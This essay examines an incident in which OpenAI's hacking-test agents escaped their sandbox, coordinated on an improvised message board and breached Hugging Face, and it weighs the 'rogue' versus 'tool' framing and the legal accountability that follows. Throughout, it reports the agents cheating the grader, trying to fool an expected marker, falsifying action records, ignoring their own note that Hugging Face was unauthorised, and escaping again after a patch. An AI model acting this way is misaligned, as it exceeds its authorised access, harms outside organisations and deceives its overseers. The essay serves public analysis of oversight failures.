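OpenAI used ExploitGym to test how well its newest models could hack. ExploitGym is a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into a practice program through a particular weakness and retrieve hidden text as proof. Each agent was a copy of a language model that could run commands on a computer. OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, to measure the agents' full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to keep them off the internet.

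Each agent had instructions to use only the specified weakness and a warning that it would fail if it used another method. Many of the exercises probably can't be solved that way. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of them, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent are impossible.

On 8 July agents stuck on such exercises began leaving notes for one another in an internal OpenAI system that was not meant for messages. By 13 July about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Some got out of the test environment and onto the internet. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents obtained passwords to its live systems, read some internal data and copied four private code repositories. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model OpenAI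 had trained to be persistent. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack was mainly a search for information about how OpenAI marked the exercises. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate correct answers by cheating, but in the text they wrote while working, they predicted that an automated marker would check their methods. Much of what they did over the following days was an attempt to fool that marker. OpenAI had never set one up, so an agent could have handed in an answer it got by cheating and passed.

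OpenAI did not end the intrusion. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left behind and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

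### Three warnings

Staff at OpenAI had noticed similar behaviour in the weeks before the attack.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to the hacking tests and an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the tests need not stop |
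| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system, which had crashed | Took the system offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, tightened access, and resumed the tests on 7 July |

OpenAI writes that on 5 July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Responders had identified a message board eight days earlier, so some employees knew, but the people with the authority to stop the tests apparently did not. This is the first of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability, too many contributors, and it would apply equally to a chemical leak.

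OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This is rather generous to the company, because by 5 July nobody needed hindsight to see that agents in a hacking test had taken over a system outside the test. Staff responded by closing the route the agents had used and reporting the flaw to the software's supplier. But they restarted the tests two days later, and by 9 July agents had found another way out.

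Anthropic and Meta also disclosed intrusions by their own agents that summer, and neither had noticed them until OpenAI's became public, according to a New York Times op-ed reprinted by DT Next. The writer, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, says both companies have released far less detail than OpenAI. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April. The op-ed's writer also accuses OpenAI of failing to disclose another incident even when 31 members of Congress asked, and mentions an allegation, which OpenAI disputes, that the company pressed employees to limit the investigation into it.

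### The case against "rogue"

Critics of the word "rogue" focus on the decisions people at OpenAI made. In an interview that the AI Now Institute promoted on its site, Heidy Khlaaf accused the company of "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that "could have perfectly prevented this incident". OpenAI's list of lessons supports much of this. The company now wants several independent controls, so that one failure can't let an agent out, and it calls isolation and minimal access rights as vital as ever. "Perfectly" goes too far, since the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, but OpenAI still chose to resume the tests on 7 July.

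In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and writer on AI, argues for dropping the word "rogue" because OpenAI turned off the safeguards, set tasks that had no answer, and left the agents an indirect connection to the internet. He thinks "off leash" is more accurate. He also objects to the number 1,200, which suggests 1,200 independent actors when nearly all of them were one model running many times. This is a good point about responsibility too, because investigators would have had to ask each of 700 human attackers why they joined, whereas 700 copies of two models all lead back to one developer.

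OpenAI's monitoring produced alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and people read them, so Salvaggio is wrong that the company did not even monitor the model. The correction helps his case, because OpenAI cannot say it hadn't seen anything.

In her Bloomberg column *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, the journalist Parmy Olson criticised a blog post in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the agents' activity a "civilization", described shutdowns as deaths and compared one agent to Philip II of Macedon. Olson wrote that "the danger is real, but the failures were human". She argued that words such as "conspiring" and "rogue" make it easy to forget that OpenAI lacked proper safeguards and had seen warnings. She also objected to the word "labs", which she said makes companies seeking billions from shareholders sound like scientific institutions. Patel replied that he saw no value in avoiding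 words like "intention" and "motivation" when the behaviour is hard to understand without them.

In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, Anika Collier Navaroli compared the agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi after learning on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment. The comparison makes the intrusions seem less dramatic, but it isn't much help to someone who denies that software has motives, because the child plainly wanted to play a game. It works better as a point about supervision, since a hotel would send the parents the bill for anything the child charged to its account.

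### The case against "tool"

Other observers worry more about descriptions that make the agents sound like ordinary faulty software. Their best evidence is that the agents went against their instructions. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents often noted, in the text they generated before acting, that their actions were unintended. One log reads "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack got under way, more than 90 percent joined the attack.

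Fortune (2026) had told readers in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task. OpenAI had already said that its models were trying to solve the test and had no malicious intent. In this case, describing the AI as having less of a mind made the product look better, because a machine that doesn't know it is doing wrong reflects better on its manufacturer than one that writes a note saying an action is off limits and then performs it.

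OpenAI's staff mended the hole on 5 and 6 July, and the agents escaped again two days later. A pressure cooker doesn't look for another way to let out steam once somebody has replaced its faulty valve. An investigator who thinks of the agents as ordinary equipment will recommend mending the hole, which didn't prevent the next escape.

The op-ed argues that the agents were not sentient, but that the technology was not "simply a tool of its wielder" either. It says even developers don't understand which boundaries their models will respect. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she personally considered the incident a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. Neither offers the agents' independence as an excuse. The op-ed calls on companies to define which incidents they must disclose and when outsiders must investigate, keep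 records that show any tampering, stop AI from switching off its own alarms, and give up training methods that make deception harder to detect.

### Where the two readings meet

OpenAI's explanation of the agents' behaviour should satisfy some people in both camps. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In one exercise, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. When their proper tools weren't working, other agents probed systems they should not have been in and got credit for it. OpenAI's review found that both kinds of behaviour increased during training runs that contributed to the research model.

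Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI's training had been rewarding the habits that led to the attack. The critics can say that no mind is needed to explain this. Those who fear the agents can say that the company built something that looks for ways around its limits, and that better security will only delay it. OpenAI's plan for preventing a repeat includes both tighter security and changes to training, so the company also treats the problem as more than a security flaw.

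The disagreement over words also hides how similar the accusations against OpenAI are. Olson, who dislikes "rogue", wrote that the company had admitted to spotting warnings and failing to act. The op-ed's writer, who uses "gone rogue" in the first sentence, counted three alarms that OpenAI failed to respond to adequately. Both writers name OpenAI as the company that built the agents and describe what its staff neglected.

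OpenAI's own figures also support Salvaggio's point about safeguards. In early experiments after the incident, the company found that agents were over 100 times less likely to break into outside systems during the hacking tests when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for its products. OpenAI measured this itself and says only that the drop "can" be that large. If the figure is roughly right, most of the danger depended on how OpenAI chose to run the tests.

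### The Associated Press advice

On 23 September the Associated Press Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, posted a reminder that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand", and told writers to avoid language that gives AI human characteristics. Landymore (2026) collected the objections in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make confident metaphysical claims. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that people use mental language all the time without meaning it literally. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that AIs clearly do think and understand.

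All three work for companies that sell AI, which is a reason to check their arguments but not to reject them. Shevlin's argument seems right about ordinary speech. Someone who says the printer hates her does not blame the printer, and still sends the repair bill to whoever leases it to the office. The experiments on blame give this some support, since making an AI seem more human did not reliably lower the company's blame rating.

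The post's words did not include "rogue". A reporter could follow the advice and still describe what worried Wijk and colleagues by writing, for example, that the agents generated text saying Hugging Face was off limits and then attacked it. This keeps the important fact without claiming that the software understood anything. The rule against attributing human traits to software therefore does not require anyone to call the agents mere tools, although its defenders and opponents often argue as if it did.

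Navaroli quotes a further part of the advice, which asks journalists to describe a system's function and performance, and also to identify its makers and the people it might affect. This part matters more for accountability. Consider two invented headlines:

> Test software gains access to outside servers
>
> OpenAI let rogue agents keep running after three warnings

The first attributes no thoughts or wishes to a machine, but it names nobody who could answer for what happened. The second names the company and its mistake, though critics of the word "rogue" would object to it. A newsroom that followed only the rule against attributing human traits to machines could publish the first.

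The Associated Press itself accepts that some software acts with a degree of independence. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, reports that the May 2026 edition added an entry on "AI agent", for systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution. The phrase "on behalf of" gives a reporter reason to ask whom the agent was acting for. In November, Davis made a different complaint in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, that human terms can exaggerate the threat. They can do so without shifting any blame, since a frightened public may be even angrier with the company.

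### What the label did to accountability

Khlaaf predicted that describing the models as autonomous would let OpenAI escape responsibility. So far the company has not escaped public accountability. The day OpenAI's report came out, Axios published *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a headline with the company as its subject. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices in the United States, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies.

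These inquiries don't prove that the label "rogue AI" was harmless. According to Axios, the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so no headline about that incident could have caused or prevented it. Hawley might have acted sooner, later or not at all if every newspaper had written "OpenAI's software" instead. The label may have drawn attention to a technical story that few people would otherwise have read, and some of that attention then reached the company. It may also have drawn attention away from the on-call decision of 27 June. Both descriptions circulated together in July 2026, so we can't observe what effect either would have had alone.

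Headlines and op-eds also called the Anthropic and Meta incidents "rogue", but OpenAI published much more about its own and received more detailed criticism. This suggests that what the public can ask about depends more on what a company discloses than on whether an incident is called rogue. The evidence is weak, because the incidents also differed in scale, and a larger one would have attracted more questions whatever it was called.

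OpenAI used milder words than its critics. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company said the models "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The models are the subject of the sentence, as critics would expect, but the admission is also about the developers, because a model is misaligned when it does not do what its developers meant it to do. A larger weakness is that the technical report describes the agents' behaviour almost hour by hour but the decisions of OpenAI's staff in only a few sentences.

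The outside investigation had the same imbalance because of its scope. OpenAI requested the review (Fortune, 2026) and agreed the scope with the investigators. The seven questions they could look into included which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, the quality of OpenAI's response and the events of May. OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public, although Wijk and colleagues say they noted any important removals.

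As a result, the public has an independent account of what the machines did but only the company's account of what its people did. This comes close to what the critics feared, and careful language would not have prevented it. Even if Wijk and colleagues had replaced every "realized" with "generated text stating", nobody from outside would have asked the on-call staff why they let the tests continue.

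METR took no payment, but it depends on good relations with AI companies, and its investigators write that fear of discouraging future invitations influenced some drafting decisions. They also relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and could not rule out that the model misled them, since other copies of it had joined the attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants later investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the causes. Those investigations would still not cover the managers, whom a regulator or a congressional committee could question under oath.

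It is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the intrusion to California. With no reported injuries, the answer under SB 53 depends largely on whether the agents deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts, but in the cases they saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated marker. A lawyer could argue that a marker isn't monitoring, in which case cheating to fool it would not trigger the reporting duty.

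### Intent and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

A person who did to Hugging Face what the agents did would probably face prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The act punishes someone who "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorisation. Some of its offences require only recklessness, or no fault at all, about the resulting damage, but the access must still be intentional.

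It is hard to find anyone at OpenAI who had the intent or knowledge required. Its engineers intended the agents to break into practice programs, and as far as anyone has shown, none of them intended an attack on Hugging Face. The warnings help to show that the people who let the tests continue were careless, and perhaps reckless, but that isn't enough. Courts sometimes treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as equivalent to having it, but failing to pass an alert to the right manager isn't deliberate avoidance. Prosecutors would have a better case against a company that saw its agents attack outsiders and then repeated the same test, practically certain of the result.

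The only written evidence of an intention to enter Hugging Face is in the agents' logs. If an employee had written that the client had authorised only one server and then broken into another, a prosecutor would use the note as evidence of intent. OpenAI could also be criminally liable for the break-in, because American law often attributes to a company the crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and partly for its benefit. Software is not an employee, so this rule does not cover the agents' actions. The critics' view that the models intend nothing implies that, under this statute, nobody intended the intrusion.

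This is no reason to call the agents employees, but it shows that the more mechanical description can sometimes favour the company, and that the result depends on what the statute requires. Legislators could amend the act to hold the developer responsible for conduct that would have been a crime if a person had done it, a test SB 53 uses in defining catastrophic risk. They could also punish anyone who recklessly runs a system that breaks into other people's computers. Such a rule would be close to the red line against autonomous hacking, but it would require the developer to comply.

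Hugging Face could sue for compensation, but the same act would be of limited use. Victims with losses of at least $5,000 in a year can bring civil claims, but they too must show a violation, including intentional access. The act also rules out claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, which is roughly what Khlaaf accuses OpenAI of.

An ordinary negligence claim would suit the facts better. In California, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from pleading that the agents had acted autonomously, and the warnings in the table would support the plaintiff's case. OpenAI could still argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack on an outside company, because the earlier incidents its responders had handled were mostly inside its own systems. Hugging Face's lawyers could counter with the agents' unauthorised use of the internet in May, provided they could find out who had seen it and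 whom they had told.

A negligence claim would also be difficult because California courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, and much of what Hugging Face lost was probably staff time spent replacing passwords and checking servers. Hugging Face would face the same obstacle if the intruder had been a badly supervised employee.
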